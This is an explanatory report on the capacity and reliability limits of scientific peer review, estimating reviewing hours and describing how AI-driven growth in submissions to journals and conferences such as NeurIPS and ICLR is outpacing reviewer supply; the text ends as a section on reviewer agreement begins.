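# The limits of human peer review: capacity, reliability and what happens as research output grows

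## What peer review is and what it is meant to check

In peer review, independent experts judge research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. These experts, called reviewers or referees, usually work without pay. They read the paper and advise whoever decides on it, which is the editor at a journal and mostly an area chair at a large conference. An area chair oversees a batch of papers and recommends what to do with each. Many scientists regard peer review as the main hurdle a finding must clear to be published.

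### One paper at a journal

Suppose a team sends a paper to a biology journal. Staff run a quality check, and an editor then decides whether to send the paper to reviewers. The open-access publisher PLOS tells its editors, in *Manuscript evaluation*, to weigh methodological rigour, interest to the research community and fit with the journal's scope. An editor who thinks the paper falls short can reject it at this stage. This is called a desk rejection, and it takes no reviewer time.

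If the paper passes the initial checks, the editor has to find reviewers. Editors at the publisher BMC look for expertise and experience and watch for conflicts of interest, according to BMC's *Editorial process after submission*. Some of the people invited decline. PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers* asks experts to accept only if they have the knowledge, time and objectivity, and to aim to finish within ten days. The process can take much longer. At one Springer Nature journal, it typically takes 12 days to secure the reviewers and 22 more to get all their reports, or about five weeks in total, according to figures its editors publish in *From the Editors*.

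A reviewer's report at PLOS ONE includes answers to a few set questions, such as "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and a free-text review that goes to the authors. The reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it unless a reviewer signs the review. The editor reads the reports and accepts the paper, rejects it, or asks for minor or major revisions. The editor often sends a revised paper back to the same reviewers, so one paper can take up their time more than once.

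The editor makes the decision after considering the reviewers' recommendations, and PLOS ONE warns reviewers that the majority need not prevail. When reviewers disagree fundamentally, the editor may show each of them all the reports and ask for further comments. Authors whose paper is rejected can take it to another journal, where it counts as a new submission and the whole process starts again.

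### How a large conference differs

In computer science, conferences publish much of the important work and review it on a fixed schedule. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a single deadline for all papers, so it needs all its reviewers in the same few weeks. Under the 2026 schedule (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reports. The schedule also set aside a week in July for emergency reviews. Authors received the reviews on 22 July, and discussions ended on 10 August.

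At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, reviewers first bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to match people to papers. Each paper normally gets about three reviews. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who were the programme chairs in 2021, report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that 99.7% of that year's submissions had at least three reviews by the time the authors saw them. That took more than 8,000 reviewers and 708 area chairs, all unpaid. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names.

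The authors then get a few days to respond. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), they can write up to 10,000 characters in answer to each review and report new results, but they can't upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a pilot, begun in 2026, in which the area chair writes a short synthesis of the reviews before the authors respond, so that the authors know which concerns could change the outcome. Area chairs can overrule even a unanimous set of reviewers, though NeurIPS then expects a justification as thorough as a full review.

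The lack of a revision round can add to reviewers' workload. A journal editor who sees a promising paper with a serious but fixable problem can ask for major revisions and send the new version back to reviewers who already know it. At NeurIPS, if the reviewers' deep reservations turn out to be right, the area chair encourages the authors to revise the paper and submit it elsewhere. The next venue receives it as a new submission, probably with new reviewers who have to start from the beginning.

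### Selecting, checking and improving

Editors want three different things from a review. They want help choosing which papers merit space and attention, based on how important or interesting the work is. They want to know whether the paper is sound, meaning that its claims follow from its evidence. And they want advice that helps the authors improve the paper.

Venues give these jobs different weight. PLOS ONE's reviewers judge whether the work is technically rigorous and ethical, and the journal says it does not select for "importance" as many others do. However, the first item on its list of points for reviewers to consider is how significant the claims are for the discipline. The biology journal eLife assesses both merit and rigor, but separately. Its editors rate the significance of the findings on a scale from "useful" to "landmark" and the strength of the evidence on another scale.

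A paper can report important results without fully supporting its claims. One eLife assessment, which Sciety lists among its evaluations of preprints (papers that authors post publicly before review), concerns brain recordings from infant rats during sleep. The assessors judged the recordings excellent and the results important for the field, but they found the overall demonstration incomplete and wanted more analysis and experiments before they would accept the claims. A plain "accept" or "reject" would not have conveyed both the strengths and the gaps they found.

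NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) define "quality" as technical soundness and "significance" as likely impact, and reviewers score each from 1 to 4. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 to 6 that combines both. A 5 goes to a technically solid paper with high impact. A 2 can mean technical flaws, while a 1, the lowest score, can go to a paper whose results are already well known, even if it is entirely correct. A low overall score alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers found the paper unsound or insignificant.

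Success at one of these jobs is little evidence of success at the others. Suppose a mathematical paper has a subtle gap in one of its lemmas. Three reviewers might agree, correctly, that the theorem would matter a great deal if it were true, and give excellent advice about the introduction and the related work. If the authors followed all of that advice, the paper would be more persuasive but would still have the gap. A reviewer can also check every step of a proof and find no errors, even though nobody needed the result.

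Selecting papers and checking their soundness also involve different work. An expert can often tell how interesting a paper is from the first few pages, but checking whether it is sound means going through the details. So a study showing that reviewers pick papers that later collect many citations would be evidence about selection, but it wouldn't show how many errors those reviewers missed.

The jobs overlap somewhat. A false result has little merit, and a reviewer who finds a mistake has usually improved the paper. But the reviewer has to look for mistakes, and the rules don't guarantee that. On the NeurIPS confidence scale, a reviewer can be "fairly confident" in an assessment while stating that "Math/other details were not carefully checked". Only reviewers who choose the top rating state that they checked the details carefully. Authors put their proofs and experimental details in appendices,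 and the 2025 guidelines left anything beyond nine pages of content to the reviewer's discretion, so a reviewer could skip a proof in the appendix without breaking any rule.

### A young practice with changing aims

Formal refereeing began at the journals of scientific societies in the early nineteenth century. The historian Melinda Baldwin follows its development in her book *In Referees We Trust?* (2026). A popular story instead dates peer review to 1665, when Henry Oldenburg founded the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in London and supposedly asked experts which papers to print. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, rejects this story, tracing it to an influential 1971 sociology paper and explaining that Oldenburg kept tight control of the journal himself.

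Peer review at the Royal Society started with an 1831 proposal by the polymath William Whewell that two fellows write a joint report on each paper. Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock were the first to try this, but they disagreed so strongly about the paper that they struggled to draft anything both would sign.

Those early referees advised the editor whether a paper contained anything obviously embarrassing, and nobody necessarily expected them to judge whether its findings were true. Later in the century, as scientists began to complain about the number of bad papers, some came to see the referee as a gatekeeper for the whole literature. Many important journals still did without referees. The editors of *Nature* relied on their own judgement well into the twentieth century, and refereeing was rare outside Britain and America. When the editor of the American journal *Physical Review*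 sent Albert Einstein a referee's report on a paper he had submitted in 1936, Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the manuscript to specialists before it was printed, and that he would publish elsewhere.

External refereeing became the norm only after the Second World War, partly because of workload. Government funding had multiplied the number of scientists and papers, and editors could not keep up. At *Science*, the editorial board had done its own refereeing for half a century. In the 1950s its members complained that the job was "neither the best use of their time nor pleasant, satisfying work" and agreed to send papers to outside experts. This spread the work over more people, easing a shortage of reviewing time that is again a problem today.

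Workload doesn't explain the prestige of peer review, which Baldwin attributes to American politics in the 1970s, when members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation's grants and scientists defended review by colleagues as indispensable to science. The term "peer review" replaced "refereeing" in the United States at about the same time. Other countries followed more slowly. In 1989 the editors of the British medical journal *The Lancet* still insisted that reviewers were "advisers not decision makers", but by the 1990s few holdouts remained anywhere.

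Nobody in this history set up refereeing to detect fraud or to rerun an author's analysis, but expectations have since grown. *The aims of peer review*, from the European research integrity project PRINTEGER, lists keeping the research record free of fraud as one of four purposes that people now assign to peer review. Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, describe this responsibility as fairly recent and still controversial.

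In an interview for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fraud and Peer Review* (2022), Baldwin could not think of a documented case in which peer review had uncovered fraud, although she thought some editors had probably caught cases and dealt with them confidentially. Reviewers are unlikely to catch much fraud because they work from the manuscript that the authors chose to write and seldom examine the underlying code or data.

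### Capacity, reliability and the verification bottleneck

Capacity is one of two limits on what peer review can do. It is the number of hours of qualified reviewing that a journal, conference or field can obtain in a given period. Hours from a volunteer who can't follow the argument add nothing.

Journals also can't easily buy more reviewing capacity. Fourie (2026) argues in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* that referee time is a journal's limiting resource, and that editors end up rationing it because journals pay referees little or nothing and a fee does not easily change referees' reasons for giving their time.

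Reliability is how far one can depend on reviewers' judgements. Part of it is consistency, or whether a different set of reviewers would have reached the same verdict on the same paper. The other part is accuracy, especially whether reviewers notice errors. Reviewers can be consistent without being accurate, since three people can agree about a paper and all miss the same mistake.

Easing one of the two limits tends to make the other worse. Suppose a field has 12,000 hours of reviewing available and receives 1,000 submissions each month. Each paper can have 12 hours, enough for three four-hour reviews. If submissions double and the hours don't, each paper gets six. The editors can keep three reviewers and halve the time each one spends, or keep the four-hour reviews and get only one or two per paper. They could also desk-reject half the papers and review the rest as before. More generally,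 *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) states that if researchers produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the checking available per manuscript falls roughly as 1/k, unless institutions add other resources.

A field has a verification bottleneck when people can produce results faster than qualified people can check them. The speed of checking then limits how fast the field gains knowledge it can rely on, and extra papers either wait for review or go without a proper check.

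Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, uses the term more narrowly, for a result of an economic model. Editors in the model can't see how good a researcher is, but they can see the scope of the work. Scope is informative as long as weaker researchers find ambitious projects hard to imitate. When research becomes easier to produce, imitation becomes easier too, so editors have to require more scope to tell strong researchers from weak ones. The added material also needs review. Eventually no finite amount of reviewer time is enough, and editors have to accept telling strong and weak researchers apart less accurately.

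More scrutiny then goes to weaker work. The model assumes that reviewers offer more time when they expect it to establish more science, so they offer less. Beyond some point, verified knowledge and reviewing capacity both stop growing and may shrink, even though editors are choosing as well as anyone could. This result depends on editors being unable to observe quality directly. If they could, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge or reviewing capacity. The result also depends on the assumption about why people review, though Achim cites survey evidence that a paper's expected contribution is among the main reasons reviewers give for saying yes.

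The question has become pressing in 2026 because AI has made papers much easier to produce. Within limited areas of machine learning, one system reported this year could generate ideas, write and run the code, analyse the experiments and draft the manuscript. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) predicts that the bottleneck in science will move from generating ideas to verifying them. Submissions are already growing faster than the supply of reviewers, and Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of the reviewing falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes peer review as meant to be a second look, but a researcher with many AI agents can produce more results than one person can read. Reviewers then receive work that nobody has checked, and according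 to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), they can't realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or trace every assumption behind a conclusion.

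## How many hours reviewing takes and who does it

The time that reviewers spend in a year is the product of three numbers:

reviewing hours = submissions × reviews per submission × hours per review

Only submissions that are not desk-rejected count towards reviewing hours. Organizers of a large conference know exactly how many submissions and reviews it has, since one system handles them all. Nobody has these figures for journals as a whole, so researchers estimate them from the number of published articles. For the time per review, they rely on what reviewers remember.

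### A worldwide estimate for journals

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, began with the 4,701,988 articles that the Dimensions database lists for 2020. They assumed that journals accept 55% of the papers they send to reviewers, which implies that journals rejected another 3.85 million papers after review. They then allowed three reviews for each accepted paper (two in the first round and one of the revised version) and two for each rejected paper:

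(4.70 million × 3) + (3.85 million × 2) = 21.8 million reviews

At six hours each, that makes about 131 million hours, or roughly 65,000 people reviewing full-time for a year.

The acceptance share and the numbers of reviews come from Publons, a website where researchers record the reviews they have done. Publons' *Global State of Peer Review 2018* says they are based on general knowledge of the industry, not specific data. They still look reasonable, because they imply 2.55 reviews per reviewed submission, close to the average of 2.7 recorded in ScholarOne, a system that journals use to manage submissions. The total also isn't very sensitive to the acceptance share. It would rise by only 17% if journals accepted 45% of reviewed papers instead of 55%.

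In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel and colleagues value this time at about $1.5 billion for the United States. They averaged the salaries of a postdoctoral researcher ($65,000) and a full professor ($179,736) and divided by 1,767 working hours, which gives $69.25 an hour. They assumed that American researchers write 16.68% of the world's reviews, the same as their estimated share of articles, which comes to 3.64 million reviews at 6 hours each. The same method gives $627 million for China and $391 million for the United Kingdom.

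Countries don't review in proportion to what they publish. In Publons' figures, the United States supplied 32.9% of reviews and 25.4% of articles, while China supplied 8.8% of reviews and 13.8% of articles. If those ratios still held in 2020, the estimated value of reviewers' time that year would be closer to $2 billion for the United States and about $400 million for China.

### Is the total an underestimate?

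Aczel and colleagues think their total is almost certainly too low. Dimensions covers about 87,000 journals, while a broader directory lists nearly 100,000 refereed journals and proceedings. They left out conference papers and the time editors spend, and they counted a review that several colleagues wrote together as one person's work. They also chose cautious values where they were unsure. For example, surveys had put the typical time per review at 5, 6 and 8.5 hours, and they used 6.

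However, some of their choices raise the estimate. They allowed six hours for every review, including re-reviews of revised papers, which they accept are probably quicker. LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific sinkhole*, asked 308 reviewers about their work in 2020 and found a median of four hours for a first review and two for a re-review. With those times, the same formula gives 78 million hours.

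That figure is probably too low because it is based on a median. Calculating a total requires the mean, which a few very long reviews can pull far above the median. *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025) cites a survey of academics in several disciplines in which the median reviewing time per article was five hours and the mean was nine. LeBlanc and colleagues chose medians because their data were skewed in the same way. Their sample was also small, recruited mainly through social media, and 44% Canadian.

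The table below varies only the time per review and keeps everything else in the 2020 estimate fixed.

| Time per review | Source of the time | World total, 2020 | Cost in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, then 2 for a re-review | Medians from LeBlanc and colleagues | 78 million hours | $0.9 billion |
| 5 hours | Median from Publons | 109 million hours | $1.3 billion |
| 6 hours | Aczel and colleagues | 131 million hours | $1.5 billion |
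| 9 hours | Mean cited in *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* | 196 million hours | $2.3 billion |

Time per review is the least certain of the three numbers, although the choice of database matters nearly as much. LeBlanc and colleagues estimated the worldwide cost at $1.1 to $1.7 billion when they counted only published papers in Scopus, a smaller database. Their estimate rose to $6 billion when they switched to Dimensions, added rejected papers and assumed six hours per review. The abstract of *A billion-dollar donation* gives a figure of "over 100 million hours", which seems accurate only to an order of magnitude. That figure is also getting old, though *Peer Review at Capacity* (2026), an editor's account of the pressure on reviewing, still quotes it.

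### Enough people, but uneven work

In *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature*, Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues (2016) used a mathematical model of biomedicine to examine whether there are enough people to do the reviewing, which total hours alone don't show.

"The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature" (2016) estimated that about 1.8 million reviewers spent 63.4 million hours on 9.0 million reviews in 2015. The estimate started from the 1.1 million articles that MEDLINE, an index of biomedical journals, listed for that year, and used a survey to estimate how often authors had resubmitted each paper. It assumed that editors reject a quarter of submissions without review, that an average of 2.5 reviewers read a paper in each round, and that 90% of reviewed papers go to a second round.

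They then counted the people who could have reviewed. The broadest definition included anyone who had co-authored a paper that year, or 6.4 million people. The narrowest included only first and last authors, or 2.1 million. If all of them had done about five reviews a year, as active reviewers do, supply would have exceeded demand by 15% to 249%, depending on the definition.

This model probably overestimates demand. Its assumptions imply 4.75 reviews per reviewed submission, far more than the 2.7 that ScholarOne recorded. Its formula for resubmissions also seems to be wrong. In the worked example, 1,000 manuscripts produce 5,450 submissions, but authors submit each manuscript at most three times, so the total can't exceed 3,000. If the model used the formula this way, it overestimated demand further. Either problem would mean that the true surplus is larger than estimated.

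However, this surplus only counts people. Kovanis and colleagues didn't match papers to reviewers qualified to judge them, and an immunologist with time to review is little help to an editor with a paper on knee surgery.

They also found that 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. The range is wide because it depends on who counts as a researcher. If every co-author counts, the active reviewers look like a small minority, because most co-authors review nothing.

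The data behind this result came from Publons, where many people's records are incomplete. Preston and Culley, who both worked for Publons, repeated the analysis in *A Comparison of Reviewer Contribution Distributions in Publons* after removing people whose records were probably incomplete. They found that the busiest 20% did 59% of the reviews across all fields and 51% in biomedicine. Their figures cover only people who had reviewed at least once, so they are better evidence than those from Kovanis and colleagues of how active reviewers share the work, but weaker evidence of how many researchers review at all.

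Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, compared the number of reviews researchers did with the number their own submissions required. Depending on the assumptions, between 12% and 44% of researchers at four British ecology journals did more than twice as many reviews as their submissions required, and between 20% and 52% did less than half as many.

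The average number of hours per researcher is misleading because a small group does much of the reviewing. In the biomedical model, 1.8 million reviewers spent 63.4 million hours, or about 35 hours each. But the top 5% supplied 18.9 million of those hours, or about 210 each, while everyone else averaged about 26. If submissions doubled and editors kept inviting the same people in the same proportions, the average would rise to only about 70 hours a year, but the busiest reviewers would need about 420, more than a fifth of a full-time researcher's year.

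### Which countries and career stages supply the reviews

Publons grouped the 20 regions with the most research output into established ones, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, and emerging ones, such as China, India and Brazil. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers in established regions completed 1.95 reviews for each paper they submitted, compared with 0.66 in emerging regions. The gap may have narrowed since, because the number of reviews China completed each year more than tripled over that period.

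Senior researchers also seem to do more of the reviewing. In *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, Bogner and Verdecchia (2026) surveyed 120 reviewers and estimated that they averaged 25 to 32 reviews a year. Fourteen had done more than 36 reviews for conferences alone, and 12 of those 14 had tenured positions, compared with 81 of the 120 overall. The survey went to the reviewing committees of the field's main conferences, so its respondents review more than most people in the field. Aczel and colleagues cite a much lower average from Publons, 4.73 reviews a year.

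Surveys and platforms can also miss work by junior researchers, who often help with reviews without credit, according to *Peer Review at Capacity*. Such help may be uncommon in software engineering, since 85 of the 120 reviewers said they never delegated a review.

### Why the same people do so much

One cause is how editors look for reviewers. Aczel and colleagues point out that senior researchers appear more often in literature searches and that editors favour people they already know. Editors on Publons also tended to choose reviewers from their own region, and about 96% of these editors were from established regions. The editor and reviewer came from the same region in 38% of reviews, compared with the 14% expected if editors had chosen reviewers in proportion to each region's reviewing. Springer Nature's *Is there a strain on peer review?* similarly argues that the burden falls mainly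 on Western researchers because Western editors pick them.

Researchers in emerging regions review less mainly because editors ask them less. They agreed to 56.6% of invitations, compared with 49.5% in established regions. People who get many requests can accept a smaller share of them, and acceptance has been falling in some places. At the journal *Family Medicine*, it dropped from 71% in 2010 to 38% in the first months of 2026, as Morley, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Decreasing Reviewer Engagement Trends at Two STFM Journals*.

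The hardest cause to remove is that few people are qualified to judge any particular paper. Researchers in Publons' survey most often declined reviews because they were too busy with their own research or because the paper was outside their expertise. More than half of the software engineering reviewers said that papers too far from their expertise made it harder to write good reviews. Editors could reach much of the spare capacity in the biomedical model by searching more widely for reviewers, but that wouldn't help much with a topic that only a dozen people understand.

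### The hours behind one conference

Conferences can spread the work more evenly, because the organisers assign papers to everyone in the pool. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would write only about three reviews on average.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate the reviewing time for the following year:

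30,709 submissions × 3 reviews × 2 hours = 184,254 hours

This is about 92 years of work for one researcher, at 2,000 hours a year. Reviewers had four weeks to write their reports, so the work was equivalent to 1,150 people reviewing full-time for those weeks. It is a tiny fraction of the worldwide estimate for journals, but is additional to it because that estimate left out conferences.

Arbuzov and colleagues use two hours as a "working figure" for a proper review, which seems low. Reviewers at ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, reported an average of three hours. For journal papers, *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) cites a finding that 88% of reviewers spend more than two hours on each paper.

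Three reviews per paper may be low too. ICLR (2026), another large machine learning conference, collected 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions this year, or 3.9 per submission. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that ICLR's average has stayed near four since 2021. At 3.9 reviews per paper and three hours per review, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 would have taken about 359,000 hours, nearly twice the published estimate. Neither total includes the time of the area chairs, who numbered 1,663 in 2025 and handled about 13 papers each.

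Reviewers need to know the subject, however evenly the work is spread. The NeurIPS 2025 organisers recruited more area chairs from self-nominated candidates, so more of them were new to the role at NeurIPS. The organisers also warned that their existing reviewers might not be qualified to judge papers on fast-growing topics, where the expert community was still forming.

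## Submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers

For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year, doubling about every 14 years. Submissions to the largest publishers are now growing several times faster. Achim, who collects the publishers' own figures, reports that Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up about 20% from 3.5 million in 2024. At that rate, submissions double in less than four years. Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million.

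These totals probably overstate how fast research is growing. A paper counts again each time its authors send it to another journal, and a publisher can grow by launching journals or attracting authors from its competitors. Submissions through ScholarOne grew more slowly, by 7% in 2025, to 3.86 million, according to *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026). But they were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so the increase may just have reached those journals later.

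Editors reject some of the extra papers without sending them to reviewers. At journals that use the ScholarOne submission system, editors now desk-reject 2.49 manuscripts for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022.

The preprint server arXiv doesn't organise peer review, so its submission counts show how fast people are writing papers before any journal gets involved. Monthly submissions more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). Most of the second increase seems to have happened in 2026, because arXiv's total for 2025 was only 14% higher than for 2024. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October 2026, even though arXiv had just started to limit how much each author could submit (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server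 keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

Conference submissions have grown even faster. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. That is an average of 24% a year up to 2025, then 42% in the last year. ICLR submissions rose 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in its May 2026 cycle alone, according to its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026).

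The count for ICLR 2027 is less certain because it comes from the press and social media, not the organisers. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing *Nature*, expected more than 60,000 submissions, and Hiemstra (2026) gives 60,000 in a social media post. The post includes a screenshot in which the AI researcher Denny Zhou writes that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier years combined. A table in the screenshot lists 55,972 for 2026. This appears to be a running total, since ICLR received only 19,525 papers that year, and if so, Zhou's claim is consistent with 60,000 submissions. If that figure is right, submissions roughly tripled in a year.

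### More invitations for each review

Editors were finding it harder to get reviewers long before the recent surge in submissions. According to Achim, Fox and colleagues (2017) found that the share of invitations that led to a completed review at six ecology and evolution journals fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Editors therefore needed about 1.8 invitations for each completed review in 2003 and 2.7 in 2015.

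More recent data come from Silverchair, the company behind ScholarOne. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). The average number of invitations an editor needs to get one acceptance is 1 divided by the acceptance rate:

1 ÷ 0.43 = 2.3 invitations in 2018

1 ÷ 0.22 = 4.5 invitations in 2024

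For every 100 invitations they send, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, according to Silverchair. In a survey of 139 editors of Australian journals, reported in Bizz Buzz's *Peer review is failing and science pays the price* (2026), 55% rated finding reviewers a significant or very significant challenge. Some described sending 30 or more invitations to get two reviews.

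However, the acceptance rate doesn't measure how much reviewing gets done. ScholarOne editors also more than doubled the number of invitations they sent. If they had sent 1,000 invitations in 2018 and 2,000 in 2024, they would have got 430 acceptances in 2018 and 440 in 2024, so reviewing capacity would have stayed about the same while the acceptance rate halved.

The rate at which reviewers accept invitations can fall even when they review more papers. Stephen Turner, a computational biologist, writes in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026) that he reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months while turning down more requests than ever. The rate also depends on whom editors ask. Silverchair found that the methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, while people who already have a relationship with the journal or editor accept most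 often.

Reviewers do seem to be accepting fewer reviews each. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, so if total acceptances barely changed, the average person in the pool now accepts about a third fewer reviews. This estimate is rough because the growth in invitations is published only as "over 100%", and a larger increase would mean more acceptances.

Reviewing capacity is roughly constant while submissions are rising, and at least one journal has said it can't keep up. In December 2026, Turner published a rejection letter for a paper on bioinformatics software. The editors had not sent the paper to reviewers, explaining that submissions had risen dramatically and their reviewing capacity had not kept pace.

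### What is driving the growth

Submissions are growing partly because there are more researchers, especially in machine learning. ICLR's organisers point out that much of the field's growth came before AI tools could do any substantial part of the research. But the increase in researchers can't explain much of arXiv's growth between 2024 and 2026 unless their number also nearly doubled in those two years. Boboris reports that submissions per author are rising sharply at preprint servers and similar repositories.

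Researchers have long been under pressure to publish, since jobs and grants depend on it. That makes the pressure by itself a poor explanation for a sudden jump in submissions, but it helps explain why researchers produce more papers when writing gets easier, instead of taking more free time. ICLR's organisers think even many established researchers now feel they have to use AI tools to publish more, as academic and industry jobs become more competitive.

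Journals have encouraged submissions too. Many publish special issues, collections of papers on one theme, often run by guest editors who invite contributions. Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *The Strain on Scientific Publishing*, found that the number of articles had grown faster than the number of working scientists, and that some publishers had expanded by hosting many special issues with short turnaround times. This happened before the surge of 2026, so it better explains why the system was already stretched.

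Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Science* that researchers' manuscript output rose by between 24% and 89% after they adopted large language models, as Achim reports. The increase varied with the field and characteristics of the researcher. This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence on AI writing tools, but it is observational. Some of the increase may not be due to the tools, because people who adopt them may have been about to write more anyway.

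In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite several observational studies as linking AI use to higher output, more submissions and pressure on reviewers, including a study of the management journal *Organization Science* by Gartenberg and colleagues (2026). Wang and colleagues also warn that showing AI makes papers easier to produce doesn't establish that it caused submissions to rise.

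Effects of this size are not big enough to explain all of the growth in arXiv's monthly submissions, which rose by 96% between September 2024 and September 2026. If every author had started using AI in those two years and had gained as much as the most affected group in the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, submissions would have risen by 89%, and many authors were already using AI in 2024. So either other causes contributed a lot, or newer tools raise output by more than Kusumegi and colleagues measured. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, because submissions grew fastest in 2026, when AI systems could do much more than help with the writing.

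### Why rejected papers add so much work

Authors usually send a rejected paper somewhere else. If they never give up and every venue accepts a share *a* of its submissions at random, each paper is submitted an average of 1/*a* times. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. If the rate at every venue had fallen by the same amount, the average would eventually have risen from 3.1 submissions per paper to 3.6, adding 16% to the reviewing with no increase in the number of papers written. In practice, authors abandon some papers and improve others, so the true numbers are probably lower.

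Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia*, used a computer simulation to compare the effects of resubmission and population growth. Language models played about 300 researchers, who chose topics, submitted papers and reviewed one another's work over ten simulated years. Each submission received three reviews. In some versions, new researchers equal to 10% of the starting population joined every year. In some versions, authors could pay from their budgets to resubmit rejected papers, and researchers who ran out of money left.

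| Simulated version | Submissions in year 10 | Active researchers | Reviews per active researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, no resubmission | 193 | 257 | 2.25 |
| Population growth only | 364 | 527 | 2.07 |
| Resubmission only | 489 | 221 | 6.64 |
| Both | 867 | 475 | 5.48 |

Population growth nearly doubled submissions, but the workload per person fell slightly because the new researchers also reviewed. Resubmission nearly tripled the workload because a returning paper needs three more reviews but brings no new reviewers. Resubmission also used up budgets, which left fewer people to share the work, but this effect was smaller. Even if 257 researchers had stayed active, as they did without resubmission, each would have had about 5.7 reviews.

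Lowering the acceptance rate increased the reviewing load in another pair of simulations by Jin and colleagues. One simulation kept the rate at 30%, and the other lowered it from 28% to about 20%, following the real rates of a language processing conference. Authors wrote almost the same number of new papers in both. By the end, reviewers with at least one paper to review averaged 4.6 reviews a year with the fixed rate and 5.5 with the falling rate.

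These results come from a simulation, and Jin and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact numbers could be partly chance. The simulated authors were also persistent, resubmitting more than 80% of rejected papers. Even more important, the result for population growth assumes that everyone who joins can share the reviewing. At a real conference, many newcomers can't yet review well.

Researchers have long resubmitted rejected papers, so resubmission doesn't explain why submissions rose sharply in 2026. It mostly multiplies the work that other causes create. If researchers in a field write twice as many papers and venues accept the same share, about twice as many rejected papers will be resubmitted.

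### When new authors become reviewers

More authors should also mean more potential reviewers, which is a good reason for optimism that the simulation illustrates. ICLR's organisers accept this for a field of stable size, which they expect to reach a balance where every paper can get enough qualified reviewers.

The ratio of reviewers to submissions also held roughly steady at NeurIPS for several years. The conference had about 0.9 reviewers per submission in 2021 and 0.95 in 2025, even though submissions more than doubled. The organisers did have doubts about reviewers' expertise in the newest topics.

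At ICLR, the number of reviewers stopped keeping pace with submissions in 2026. Submissions rose by 68% in a year, while the number of reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to ICLR's fact sheet. Reviewers per submission fell from 1.6 to 1.1. According to ICLR's retrospective, 18,054 people actually wrote reviews, or about 4.2 each. If ICLR 2027 has 60,000 submissions and gives each one 3.9 reviews, as in 2026, it will need 234,000 reviews. That would be 13 for each person who reviewed in 2026, so the conference would need either far more reviewers or a way to review fewer papers.

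Many papers now come from people who can't review in return. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers, and ICLR's organisers expect a much higher share for 2027. These papers were about half as likely to be accepted as papers with an author on the programme committee, but the organisers thought many of them were excellent. The problem seems to be worse at ACL Rolling Review, where 38% of the May 2026 submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Most people whose submissions supplied no reviewer sent in only one paper, so a few people submitting many papers can't explain the overload there.

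Growth in the number of authors makes this shortage worse because new authors take time to become good reviewers. Suppose a new author needs four years of experience to review well, and nobody leaves the field. If the number of authors grows by 5% a year, 82% of them have enough experience at any given time, but at 40% growth only 26% do. When growth slows, the share recovers within a few years as the newcomers gain experience. If the extra papers come from existing authors writing more, however, waiting won't help, because there are no newcomers to become reviewers.

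## How often reviewers of the same paper agree

Editors who manage to find three reviewers for a paper often get three different opinions. They can ask more people, but that takes more of reviewers' time, so the amount of reviewing a field needs depends partly on how much its reviewers disagree.

### Measuring agreement

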